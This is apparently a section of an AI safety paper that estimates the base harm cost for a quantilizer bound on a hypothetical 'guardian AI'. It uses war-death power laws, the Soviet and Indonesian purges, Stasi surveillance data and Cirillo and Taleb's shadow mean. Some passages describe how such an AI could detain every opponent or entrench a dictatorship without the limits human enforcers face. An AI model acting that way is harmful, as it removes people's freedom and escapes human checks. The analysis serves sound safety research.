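The figures are in deaths or their equivalent. The war makes up about 94% of C with the lower weight on surveillance, and surveillance makes up two-thirds of C with the higher weight. The two contribute about equally if a year under surveillance is as bad as losing one month of life. Reasonable people could choose any of these weights.

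Lost political freedom is harder to weigh because it can last. If we count the loss as one month of life per person per year, a dictatorship over 50 million people does as much harm in ten years as the war does. The estimated cost therefore depends mainly on how long the dictatorship is expected to last.

Studies of the cost of violence show the same sensitivity. Hoeffler (2017), in *What are the costs of violence?*, put the global cost of homicide and assault over one year at about 7.5 times that of war and terrorism. She estimated that non-fatal domestic violence against women and children costs far more than all of these combined, mainly because it is so common. Lomborg's *The Economics of Violence* reports that an earlier study by Hoeffler and James Fearon found nine deaths from interpersonal violence for every battlefield death in a civil war. Global Policy's *Conflict and Violence*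 reports that the same study put the cost of violence in the home at 6.5 times that of homicide and 50 times that of civil war.

Those last two ratios imply that homicide costs nearly eight times as much as civil war, which is close to the ratio of deaths. Putting a price on killings therefore changes little. The total depends more on the price put on non-fatal violence, which makes frequent, moderate harms outweigh rare, extreme ones. The average of a cost function with large weights on common harms is easier to estimate because it depends less on a few disasters.

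The designers can avoid some of the weighting because the bound applies to each harm separately. At q = 0.01, it limits expected deaths to 100 times the number expected from the officials, and it limits expected years of imprisonment in the same way. People who disagree about the weights can agree that these limits hold. They still need weights to choose q, since a smaller q might stop more attacks but increase surveillance. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how anyone would select the acceptable level of risk, which can't be answered for several kinds of harm until somebody sets the weights.

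The argument for counting only deaths is mostly about evidence. Estimates of rare disasters need long records, and historians have rough counts of war deaths over long periods, all in the same unit. Counting only deaths also avoids weighting different kinds of harm, so nobody can adjust a weight to make a war look less harmful. Deaths are a rough guide to the other harms of war, since the deadliest wars tend to be the most destructive.

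Even for war, a death count misses much of the cost. Skaperdas, reviewing studies of organized violence, notes that more than 70 countries have had civil wars since the Second World War, with a median length of over seven years and at least 16 million deaths. These wars also ruin crops, buildings and infrastructure, and severely impede economic development. A figure for battlefield deaths leaves out people who die of hunger or disease.

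The larger objection to counting only deaths is that mass surveillance and bloodless purges then have a cost of zero. Human governments often need violence to impose that much control, so their death tolls give at least some sign of it. A guardian AI that could identify and detain every member of an opposition movement might end political opposition in a country for decades without killing anyone.

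## How harm is distributed across wars, purges and surveillance

Historians have counted war deaths more thoroughly than the victims of any other security action, and since the 1940s statisticians have argued about how those deaths are distributed across wars. Death tolls exist for purges, but nobody keeps a list of small purges to compare with the large ones. The best measurements of harm from surveillance come from a single country.

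### The sizes of wars

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied records of wars between 1820 and 1945 and concluded that their sizes follow a power law, a pattern now called Richardson's law. He also concluded that new wars break out at random, at a constant average rate.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used modern methods to test both claims on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database. The database includes only wars in which at least 1,000 soldiers died in battle. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed about 16.6 million.

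A power law usually fits only the larger events, so the method has to find where it begins. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, describes the procedure, which Clauset helped to devise. For each possible starting size m, the researcher calculates the tail index that makes the observed wars most likely:

a = n / (ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the sizes of the n wars larger than m. The researcher keeps the m for which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. To check the fit, the researcher generates many artificial datasets from that curve. If fewer than 10% of them fit the curve as badly as the real wars do, the researcher rejects the power law.

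Clauset's power law is fitted to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and has a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, so its tail index is about 0.53. In the goodness-of-fit test, 78% of the simulated datasets fitted at least as badly as the real data, so the power law passed easily.

With that index, wars ten times as large are only 3.4 times as rare. About 13% of interstate wars would kill more than 100,000 soldiers, 4% more than a million and 1% more than ten million. Because the index is below 1, the average death toll is infinite unless something limits the size of wars.

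Because the formula uses logarithms, one enormous war has little influence on the estimate. Leaving out the Second World War and keeping the same starting size would raise the tail index only from 0.53 to about 0.57. The average is much more sensitive, since that war alone adds 175,000 deaths to the average over the 95 wars, 22 times the size of the median war.

Other researchers get similar values from other data. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted power laws to three datasets, and González-Val fitted one to all wars involving at least one state, including civil and colonial wars.

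| Data | Fitted by | Starting size | Density exponent | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 7,061 | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Wars involving a state, 1816–2007 | González-Val | 9,540 | 1.74 | 0.74 |
| Wars of all kinds, 1816–2007 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 3,000 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| Conflicts, 1946–2008 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1,000 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Battle deaths, 1989–2014 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1,000 | 1.64 | 0.64 |

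The datasets overlap, so these aren't five independent confirmations. They also don't all count the same thing. The 1946–2008 data contain 1,957 "events", far more than the number of conflicts in that period, so each event is probably one year of a conflict. The unit matters because *Unifying casualty distributions within and across conflicts* reports that whole wars have a heavier tail than the attacks and battles within them. For a guardian deciding whether to start a war, the whole war is the right unit, since the battles follow from the decision.

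A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, also fits. Its tail is heavy like a power law's, but its average is always finite. González-Val could not rule it out, and neither could Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel in the working paper *After the Hemoclysm*. In its appendices, posted separately as *Appendices for submission*, they repeat Clauset's calculation and find the two curves equally plausible for large wars. When they fitted curves to all 95 wars instead, a more flexible curve called the generalized gamma ranked first, the power law 11th and the lognormal 13th.

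The lognormal is no better supported than the power law. Spagat and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that the candidate curves agree closely where there are data and diverge widely beyond them, so any forecast of wars larger than those on record depends mainly on which curve the forecaster picked. This is a problem for anyone who needs the average, but it doesn't rescue the cost bound, because a few very large wars supply much of the average under any of these curves.

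### How wars grow

Officials who start a war don't choose how large it will become. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) considered three ways for a war to become very large: it could begin with intense fighting, last a long time, or intensify as it went on. Using estimates of annual battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008, they divided each year's deaths by the previous year's.

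Increases and decreases of the same size in a war's yearly death toll were about equally common. Each additional year of fighting carries roughly a 10% risk that the yearly death toll will double and a 1% risk that it will grow tenfold or more. A war's length accounts for only about 15% of the variation in its size. A conflict between the Ethiopian government and the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the Chinese civil war killed over a million soldiers between 1946 and 1949.

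Clauset and colleagues then simulated civil wars by drawing each war's duration, first-year death toll and yearly changes from the historical record. The simulation matched the whole range of war sizes, but without the yearly changes it produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to calm down, whereas the largest interstate wars show no such tendency. The researchers suggest that rebels have trouble raising more troops and money, while states can tax, conscript and bring in allies. But they had only 97 yearly changes from 18 interstate wars. To reproduce the sizes of interstate wars, they multiplied the starting death toll for civil wars by 20 and, in the version that fitted best, applied two changes per year. The result shows that escalation could produce Richardson's law, but it is weaker evidence that escalation does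 produce it.

Forecasters can say little about how many people a war will kill, even when they know which country it will be in. In simulated civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most death tolls fell between 1,000 and a million.

Officials who intend a small war sometimes get a large one, so designers can't list small and large wars as separate actions. This is a problem for the idea, discussed in the previous section, of describing security actions by their results. Håvard Mokleiv Nygård of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Falklands War of 1982 began with sanctions and bickering. The expected cost of sanctions or a limited strike has to include the small chance of a much larger war.

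### Whether war has become less deadly

If wars have become smaller or rarer since 1945, the full historical record overstates the harm today's officials would do, so estimates of C based on it are too high.

Clauset tested whether an unchanging process could produce a peace like the one since 1945. He counted large wars, defined as the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, ten of them from 1914 onwards, and only five between 1940 and 2003. He then kept the historical starting dates and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the full list. Of these simulated histories, 62% had a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and 11% had a period as violent as 1914–1939. An unchanging process would therefore produce such a peace more often than not. It would also have a 43% chance of producing another war at least as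 deadly as the Second World War in any given century.

The simulation can't show that the process is unchanging. Clauset himself estimates that the quiet would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. Spagat and colleagues think that the usual method would miss even a large change. They drew artificial samples of 50 wars, more than the real record since 1945 contains, and found that a density exponent of 1.7 could easily be mistaken for one of 1.5, even though wars with more than ten million deaths are nearly nine times as frequent at 1.5.

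Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, sided with Clauset in his book *Only the Dead*. Ohio State's Mershon Center summarizes his view as that luck can explain any apparent decline. He told an audience at West Point's Modern War Institute that "war has vastly more escalatory potential than most people realize". A review on PRIO's website accepts his finding that states haven't become steadily less likely to start conflicts, but calls his argument that the sizes of wars haven't changed "weak and confused".

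Several other groups have found a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the full range of war sizes rather than only the largest and found 1950 to be the most likely turning point. Nygård told Apollon that the wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as the earlier ones, although his colleague Nils Lid Hjort said the break could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found breaks in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994.

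Spagat and colleagues object to the data themselves. The Correlates of War list of interstate wars in the 19th and early 20th centuries includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognized at the time. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the Opium Wars. These omissions make the 19th century look more peaceful than it was. Using Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars began much less often after 1950.

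Part of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) puts the probability of a decline at no more than 0.37 when it uses raw battle deaths, and higher when it adjusts for population. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online course text, finds no trend in total deaths but a fall relative to the size of the populations and armies involved. Clauset argues that dividing by world population builds in a decline, because it amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The raw count is the relevant one for the cost bound because C is the expected number of deaths.

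*Is War Less Deadly?* also takes logarithms of the death tolls so that standard statistical tests will work. That is a reasonable way to study the typical war, but C depends on the arithmetic mean. Ten wars that kill 10,000 people each have the same average logarithm as five that kill 1,000 each and five that kill 100,000 each, but the second group kills about five times as many people.

Events since 2003 haven't settled the argument. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine began a war well above Clauset's threshold for a large one, and the post-1940 rate would produce about one or two such wars in two decades. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Those conflicts caused about 129,000 battle deaths, less than a hundredth of the toll of the Second World War.

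If the optimists are right that wars now kill a quarter as many people as they used to, and wars of every size have shrunk equally, C would fall by a factor of four and the tail index would stay the same. That reduction is useful, but it is smaller than the difference that the choice of curve makes for wars above ten million deaths.

These studies also understate harm because they count only soldiers who died in battle. Spagat and colleagues point out that the Taiping rebellion in 19th-century China caused tens of millions of deaths, of which Project Mars codes roughly 100,000 as killed in action. Better military medicine also now saves many soldiers who would once have died. *Is War Less Deadly?* puts the ratio of wounded to dead at three to one in the past and nearly ten to one for a modern army such as that of the United States. The size of both errors varies from war to war, so designers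 cannot correct for them by multiplying by a constant.

### How often a security action becomes a war

War databases leave out the actions that didn't lead to a war, which make up nearly all of the base distribution. The closest thing to a record of these actions is Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* defines a militarized dispute as a set of incidents in which one state openly and deliberately threatens, displays or uses force against another with government approval. Interstate wars are the disputes that cause at least 1,000 battle deaths.

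An earlier version of the dataset listed just over 2,000 disputes from 1816 to 1992. Dividing the 95 interstate wars by that total gives an escalation rate of roughly 4% to 5%. The rate is imprecise because the periods don't match exactly and several disputes can merge into one war. Gibler and Miller (2024), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, corrected thousands of errors in the older conflict data and filled in missing death counts. They say these gaps had prevented researchers from analysing escalation.

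If officials start a war in 4.5% of cases, a quantilizer would be nearly useless as a safeguard, because the probability cap at q = 0.01 would be 450%. But disputes already involve a threat of force, and most security work doesn't. Conflict databases seldom include border checks, inspections, patrols or diplomatic protests, so nobody knows how many of these there are for each dispute.

If there are a hundred routine actions for each dispute, the rate of war falls to about one in 2,200 actions, the cap at q = 0.01 becomes 4.5%, and C falls by a factor of a hundred. These figures fall only because the officials' work is divided into smaller actions. A guardian whose actions are that small would also take a hundred times as many, so its total risk needn't be lower. Designers therefore can't get the rate of war per action from the historical record alone. They have to decide what counts as one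 action and use the same unit for the guardian.

Governments have also fought many wars for reasons unrelated to security, such as territory, prestige and revenge. A guardian's base distribution should leave out wars that nobody started to reduce a threat. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 and attributed 58% of the motives he identified to standing, meaning rank and prestige, and only 18% to security. In a 1995 article on pre-emptive war, Dan Reiter found only three interstate wars since 1816 that one side began because it expected an imminent attack.

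Reiter's three cases are the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Security wars may be a minority, but two of these three are among the deadliest interstate wars on record. Three cases are far too few to fit a curve, and the escalation data don't help because Clauset and colleagues didn't consider why each conflict began. If escalation has little to do with the original motive, security wars will be less frequent than other wars but have roughly the same tail.

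The result can depend mostly on how one or two wars are classified. The Second World War belongs in a record of what security officials do because Britain and France declared war on Germany in response to a threat, even though Germany had invaded Poland in 1939 to conquer it. Counting the war adds as many as 16.6 million battle deaths. Excluding it leaves 38 interstate wars since 1946, with about 3.5 million battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with about four million, according to the figures in Clauset and colleagues.

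Civil wars may be a better guide than interstate wars to a guardian's behaviour. Governments nearly always describe fighting rebels as a security measure, and a guardian with authority inside countries would face threats like rebellion. Since 1946, civil wars have been five times as numerous as interstate wars and, on average, less than a quarter as deadly. Their tail is lighter because the largest ones tend to die down. But if they die down because rebels run out of resources, a guardian that could keep escalating might remove that limit.

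### Purges and mass killings

Between August 1937 and November 1938, the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, arrested more than a million people as enemies of the state. It recorded 681,692 executions for political offences in 1937 and 1938. Only about half a dozen of the 95 interstate wars in Clauset's data killed more soldiers than that, but the war statistics above don't include these executions.

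This purge grew much as a war does. NKVD Order No. 00447, which began the largest operation in July 1937, set regional quotas totaling more than 70,000 executions. Regional officials asked for higher quotas, Moscow granted them, and the police eventually shot more than 380,000 people under the order. An estimate of the deaths based on the original order would have been too low by a factor of about five. The killing stopped because Stalin ended the mass operations, not because the victims resisted.

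In Indonesia, the army and allied militias killed suspected communists in 1965 and 1966, after a failed coup that the army blamed on the Communist Party. Historians usually estimate 500,000 to a million deaths, while an official commission at the time reported about 78,500. The highest figure is more than ten times the lowest, even though the killings are within living memory. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) tries to address this kind of gap by asking experts how far recorded deaths fall short, and it treats one-sided violence (organized attacks on civilians) separately from battles.

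Purges have no well-established tail index. Fitting one would require a list that includes small purges, and governments have little reason to publish records of those. Many purges kill almost nobody. After the failed coup of 2016, the Turkish government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, which caused great hardship but would count as zero in a list of executions. A list of famous purges would include only the worst ones, making the average purge look far deadlier than it is.

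There are still reasons to expect the harm from purges to be heavy-tailed. The victims are mostly unarmed, so fighting capacity, which may limit civil wars, doesn't limit the killing. A purge also tends to produce its own evidence, since interrogators who torture suspects for the names of accomplices get more names. The upper limit on victims is the population of the country, or of every country the authorities can reach. But a purge needs many police, guards and informers, and human organizations can process only so many victims at once. A guardian with good surveillance and robots would be much less limited by this.

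Official records can present purges as security work even when they don't look like it to outsiders. The NKVD recorded its targets as spies, saboteurs and insurgents, and some officials probably believed this. A model trained to imitate security officials would learn from such records that mass arrest is a recognized response to a suspected conspiracy. Filtering purges out of the training data would require somebody to judge which threats were real, and that judgement failed in 1937.

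### Surveillance

East Germany's security service, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informers in 1989, or one for roughly every 90 residents. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, published in 2021 by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, measures the lasting effects by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of Stasi district borders after German reunification in 1990. The Stasi's district offices recruited informers at different rates, so these counties could have quite different numbers of informers for administrative reasons.

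People in East German counties that the Stasi spied on more heavily trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes and higher unemployment, and fewer were self-employed. These effects lasted long after the Stasi had ceased to exist, which suggests that a count of arrests would miss much of the harm. Comparing counties within East Germany is more convincing than comparing East and West Germany, which differed in many other ways.

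The study can't measure harm that all East Germans shared. If the Stasi helped keep the dictatorship in power for another decade, people on both sides of a district border lived under it, so the effect cancels out of the comparison. The same goes for any protest or reform that never happened anywhere in the country because people feared informers.

The heavy tail of surveillance harm comes from its shared political effects. The direct harm, such as lost trust or income, is spread over millions of people and is moderate for each of them, so no single person's loss can dominate the total. That total can be very large, but it grows roughly in line with the number of people watched and the number of years. The political harm depends on how long surveillance keeps a bad government in power, which has no obvious limit.

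Suppose a dictatorship over 50 million people has a constant 2% chance of ending each year. It will last 50 years on average, and the chance of its lasting t years falls exponentially with t, which is a light tail. If surveillance cuts the yearly chance to 0.2%, the average becomes 500 years. Under the previous section's weights, ten years of dictatorship over that many people equal a million deaths, so the expected harm rises from five million deaths to 50 million. If designers don't know the yearly chance and it could be close to zero, the distribution of lifetimes has a heavy tail, even though any fixed yearly chance gives a light one.

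No human government has yet reduced its chance of falling to zero by watching its citizens. East Germany had one of the densest networks of informers in history and still collapsed within months in 1989. But the Stasi depended on people to listen, write reports and decide what to do, and some of those people stopped cooperating. A guardian AI wouldn't have that weakness, so we can't infer much from East Germany about how long an AI's surveillance could last.

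Surveillance can also increase the harm from other actions. During the 1965 killings in Indonesia, American embassy staff in Jakarta gave the army lists of Communist Party members. Whether the designer attributes the resulting deaths to the lists or to the soldiers affects the base distribution. A designer who classifies every list as "information gathering" will estimate that compiling one does very little harm, and the guardian may then compile many.

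No dataset measures the harm from surveillance programmes across many countries, so we can't fit a distribution to it or estimate how often a modest programme becomes an oppressive one. The evidence is good enough to rule out zero harm, but it doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

### The tail of the whole record

The chance that a random security action costs more than x is a weighted sum over the different kinds of action:

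P(cost > x) = p₁P₁(X > x) + p₂P₂(X > x) + …

Here p₁ is the share of actions of the first kind, such as interstate wars, and P₁(X > x) is the chance that an action of that kind causes more than x harm. Harmless actions contribute nothing to the sum. A larger share of them makes disasters proportionally rarer, but doesn't change how quickly the chance of harm above x falls as x grows.

If one action in 2,200 leads to an interstate war, Clauset's curve gives a chance of about one in 17,000 that an action kills more than 100,000 soldiers, one in 57,000 that it kills more than a million, and one in 190,000 that it kills more than ten million. Including actions that don't lead to war makes these disasters much rarer, but each tenfold increase in deaths still makes them only 3.4 times as rare, the same as among wars alone.

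At the largest sizes, the kind of action with the lowest tail index dominates the total harm. Among the kinds that have been measured, interstate wars are the best candidate, with a tail index somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75 in published power-law fits. Purges and surveillance could have heavier or lighter tails, but their harms are counted as zero or more, so including them can only raise the probability of at least a given level of harm. The war data therefore give a lower bound on the tail of the whole record, to the extent that the share of actions that become security wars is known. This bound extends only to about 16.6 million battle deaths, the size of the largest war in the data. Estimates above that size rely on extrapolation, and a nuclear war could far exceed it.

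## Estimating the average when rare disasters dominate it

The cost bound multiplies the base cost C by 1/q, so it multiplies any error in C by the same factor. Suppose designers estimate C at 100 deaths per action when it is really 1,000. With q = 0.01, they will believe that the guardian's expected cost is at most 10,000 deaths, when the correct limit is 100,000. Unlike most averages, the average harm from war is easy to get wrong by a factor of ten. The tail index in Clauset's fit is about 0.53, which is low enough that most of the average can come from wars larger than any on record.

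### Averages that never settle

If the tail index is below 1 and the size of a war has no limit, C and the bound are both infinite for any q. Making wars rarer wouldn't help, since an infinite average multiplied by a one-in-a-trillion chance is still infinite.

The average death toll in a list of wars is always finite, but it tends to grow as the list gets longer. With an index of 0.53, the average typically rises as the number of wars to the power 0.89 (1/0.53 − 1), so a list twice as long has an average about 85% higher. Most of this growth comes from the largest war. Among 51 wars, the number in Clauset's tail, the curve predicts about one with more than 12 million battle deaths, which is close to what happened. Among 102 wars, it predicts about one with more than 44 million.

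Clauset illustrates such data by supposing that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would find long runs of tiny people, and the running average would jump whenever a giant turned up.

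### A ceiling on harm

No war can kill more people than are alive, which is about 8.2 billion, so C must be finite. For a power law that starts at m and stops at a ceiling H, the average is

mean = a/(1 − a) × m^a × (H^(1−a) − m^(1−a)) / (1 − (m/H)^a)

With a = 0.53, m = 7,061 and H = 8.2 billion, this gives about 5.6 million deaths per war. This figure and the others in this table are calculated from Clauset's curve.

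| Ceiling on deaths in one war | Mean deaths per war | Share of the mean from wars larger than the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million (the Second World War) | 303,000 | 0% |
| 82 million (1% of people alive) | 645,000 | 53% |
| 820 million (10%) | 1.9 million | 84% |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 5.6 million | 95% |

Each tenfold increase in the ceiling raises the mean roughly threefold, because H has an exponent of 0.47 in the formula. At the highest ceiling, about two-thirds of the mean comes from wars that kill more than 820 million people. The curve predicts that about one war in 700 would be that deadly, but no such war has ever been observed.

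The Second World War killed 16.6 million soldiers, the First about 8.5 million, and interstate wars since 1946 about 3.5 million. These deaths average about 560,000 for each of the 51 wars in the tail, and the remaining wars would add a little more. With the whole population as the ceiling, the model's mean is about ten times as high. The model would need a ceiling of about 60 to 80 million deaths to match the historical average.

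A ceiling of that order has some merit if we count only battle deaths, since a war can't kill more soldiers than armies can recruit. But a guardian's designers would care about civilians too, and a nuclear war would kill mostly civilians. We can't tell from the war data which ceiling is right, because no war has come close to any of the candidates above 16.6 million.

The choice of estimate can decide whether the guardian should act at all. If one security action in 2,200 leads to an interstate war, as in the earlier illustration, and 51 wars in 95 reach the tail, C is about 140 deaths per action using the historical average and about 1,400 using the 8.2 billion ceiling. At q = 0.01, the bounds are about 14,000 and 140,000 deaths. Taylor's rule was to act only if the top-ranked actions would save more lives than the bound. If they would save 50,000 on average, the guardian should act under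 the first estimate and do nothing under the second.

Uncertainty about the tail index also raises the expected harm. Clauset's estimate of 0.53 has a margin of error of 0.07. With the same starting size and the 8.2 billion ceiling, an index of 0.60 gives a mean of 2.8 million deaths, and an index of 0.46 gives 11.3 million. Someone who thinks these two equally likely should expect 7.1 million deaths, compared with 5.6 million at an index of 0.53. That increase is a reason to raise C.

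### The shadow mean

Most work on this problem for war starts from *On the tail risk of violent conflict and its underestimation* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015). The paper uses data on 565 conflicts between 1 and 2015 AD, each with at least 3,000 casualties. The counts include civilians, which puts the Second World War at about 73 million deaths.

Statisticians usually fit heavy tails with curves that have no upper limit, but casualties do have one. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the data until the limit disappears. They first convert each death toll to the same share of the 2015 world population. Then they replace each toll y with

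z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest size they consider and H is the 2015 world population, 7.2 billion. For all the wars on record the change is tiny, and a toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million. It grows only near the ceiling. A war that killed half of humanity, 3.6 billion people, would become 5 billion on the new scale, and one that killed everyone would be infinitely large.

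They can then fit a heavy-tailed curve with no upper limit to the stretched data, convert the curve back, and calculate the average it implies. They call this the *shadow mean* because it isn't visible in the data. It depends on the tail index, which is estimated from every large conflict, whereas the plain average can depend on one or two.

In Clauset's data, the fitted mean is steadier than the sample average, though a single war still moves it a lot. Leaving out the Second World War cuts the average of the tail wars by 57%, from about 560,000 deaths to about 240,000. The fitted index changes only slightly, and the fitted mean under the 8.2 billion ceiling falls by about a third, from 5.6 million to 3.8 million.

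Estimates of how far the shadow mean exceeds the plain average differ between versions of the paper. The first version, from March 2015, estimates a tail index between 0.4 and 0.7, with a central value of 0.53, and a shadow mean 3.3 to 3.8 times the average in the record. The revised version, from October 2015, estimates a tail index of 0.63 to 0.67 and claims only that the shadow mean is at least 1.5 times the average.

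| Conflicts with more deaths than | Shadow mean | Average in the record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.8 million | 12.8 million | 2.9 |
| 145,000 | 36.9 million | 17.7 million | 2.1 |
| 500,000 | 56.5 million | 28.8 million | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 65.5 million | 39.5 million | 1.7 |

The paper prints 1.85 as the last ratio, but dividing its own two figures gives 1.66.

The factor of three still circulates because Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reprints the first version. The revised figures are better to use. In the first version, a table lists 524 conflicts above a threshold, but its caption gives the total number of events as 99. The fitted curve also predicted larger wars than had occurred, and it passed the usual test of fit only after Cirillo and Taleb removed the two largest events. The revised curve passes the test with all the data.

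The estimated mean depends almost as much on how a ceiling is imposed as on where it is set. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* compares the smooth method with cutting the curve off at the ceiling. For conflicts with more than 10,000 deaths, the smooth method gives a mean of 31 million and the cut-off gives 18.8 million. (These figures contradict an earlier chapter, which claims that the cut-off gives the higher mean.) Applying the smooth method to Clauset's curve raises the mean from 5.6 million to about 9.4 million. Counting every war that the curve places above the ceiling as killing everyone raises it instead to about 10.6 million. We cannot choose between these methods statistically, because they treat all the wars on record almost identically.

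To test their tail index, Cirillo and Taleb removed up to 10% of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of cases. They also found that raising the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion lifts the shadow mean only from 36.9 to 40.4 million. They conclude that the exact ceiling makes little difference. This is true for modest changes in world population, but a ceiling ten times lower would cut their mean by more than half.

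The weakest step for estimating C is the adjustment for population. Historians' estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run to about 26 million. World population was then perhaps 220 million, so the adjustment turns the rebellion into a war that kills some 850 million people. Cirillo and Taleb themselves say that no reliable method lies behind the original number. Clauset's objection to dividing by world population also applies here, but not to Cirillo and Taleb's results without the adjustment. In those results, the plain average is too low by a factor of between 1.6 and 7.5, which supports the direction of their claim but leaves its size very uncertain.

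### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

The plain average is too low in most histories, and we have only one. It is still unbiased in the usual statistical sense, because the averages of thousands of separate histories would average out to the true mean.

Suppose Clauset's curve with the 8.2 billion ceiling were exactly right. The 51 wars in the tail would have to kill about 288 million soldiers in total for their average to reach the true mean of 5.6 million. In about 86% of possible histories, no single war kills that many, and the average nearly always falls below the mean. In the other 14%, at least one war does, and it pushes the average far above the mean. Historians in a typical history would therefore underestimate C even if they made no mistakes. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* similarly reports that 96% of single conflicts fall below the mean.

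The record also has a selection effect, because a war that killed everybody would leave no historians to record it. Cirillo and Taleb ignore this effect, judging it negligible before 1960. Since then, nuclear weapons have made it plausible that one conflict could kill everybody. That was impossible in Roman times, when a war in Italy could spread to Gaul but had no effect on the Americas or Australia. The older part of the record may therefore be a poor guide to how large a war can now become.

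Gaps between large wars are long and irregular, so only a very long peace is good evidence that such wars have become rarer. Cirillo and Taleb find that conflicts with at least five million deaths have come about 93 years apart on average. If they start at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52%. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* suggests waiting three times the average gap, or about 280 years for wars this size, before concluding that they have become rarer. A constant rate would produce a gap that long only about 5% of the time. If the timing is random, a large war is as likely next year after a long peace as after a short one.

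The same arithmetic applies to any record of security actions. If officials have taken N actions without a certain kind of disaster, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about 3/N. A million actions without the disaster are therefore consistent with a rate of one in 333,000. If the disaster would kill a billion people, it could contribute 3,000 deaths to C and 300,000 to the bound at q = 0.01. We would need about three billion actions without the disaster to show that it contributes less than one death to C.

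A disaster, by contrast, changes the estimate at once. In a reply to the economist Michael Spagat, reprinted in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Cirillo and Taleb argue that a claim that violence has fallen therefore needs far more data than a claim that it has risen. They also call it incoherent to say that violence has declined while the risk of an enormous war may be unchanged, because such wars determine the average. That criticism is correct about C, which is an average, but too strong for claims about how most people live, which can improve while the average stays the same.

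Designers might still have good reasons to think that C has fallen. Clauset acknowledges substantial evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely, but notes that all of these can break down. Cirillo and Taleb accept that somebody could produce a convincing theory of a more peaceful future, as long as nobody claims that the casualty statistics prove it. Anyone who sets C well below the shadow mean is relying on such a theory, and any resulting error in C is multiplied by 1/q in the cost bound.

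### A similar dispute over climate change

Economists have argued about the same problem in deciding how much to spend on preventing climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that limited data can make the expected loss infinite, a result now known as the *dismal theorem*. The model assumes that future income follows a bell curve whose spread must be estimated from a finite number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a curve with a heavy tail, where income falls so low that an extra dollar becomes almost infinitely valuable. For anyone averse to risk, the expected value of a guaranteed dollar in the future is then infinite. Weitzman restored a finite answer by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, using a figure like the value economists put on a human life, but for civilization as a whole.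 The recommended policy then depends heavily on that figure, which can't be estimated from climate data.

The economist William Nordhaus disagreed about how often this happens. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Weitzman had already answered earlier criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Corey Dethier, who reviewed the debate, thinks they disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policymakers should consider.

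Designers of a guardian face much the same choice when they set H. They are somewhat better placed than Weitzman if they count only deaths, because world population is a real limit. Their position becomes more like his once they count lasting harms, such as a permanent dictatorship or the loss of future generations, because those have no obvious ceiling. The designers would have to pick one, and their choice would largely determine C.

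### What the bound says relative to officials

A good reply is that the bound is meant to be relative. A quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much expected harm as the officials it learned from, and this holds at every ceiling, even if nobody knows which ceiling is right.

To see why, let H be any limit and count only the first H deaths from each action. The capped cost of action i is min(c(i), H), which is still zero or more, so the proof applies as before:

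s(1)min(c(1), H) + s(2)min(c(2), H) + … ≤ (b(1)min(c(1), H) + b(2)min(c(2), H) + …) / q

For any limit on C, the probability cap guarantees that the agent's capped cost is at most 1/q times the officials' capped cost, even if the uncapped C is infinite.

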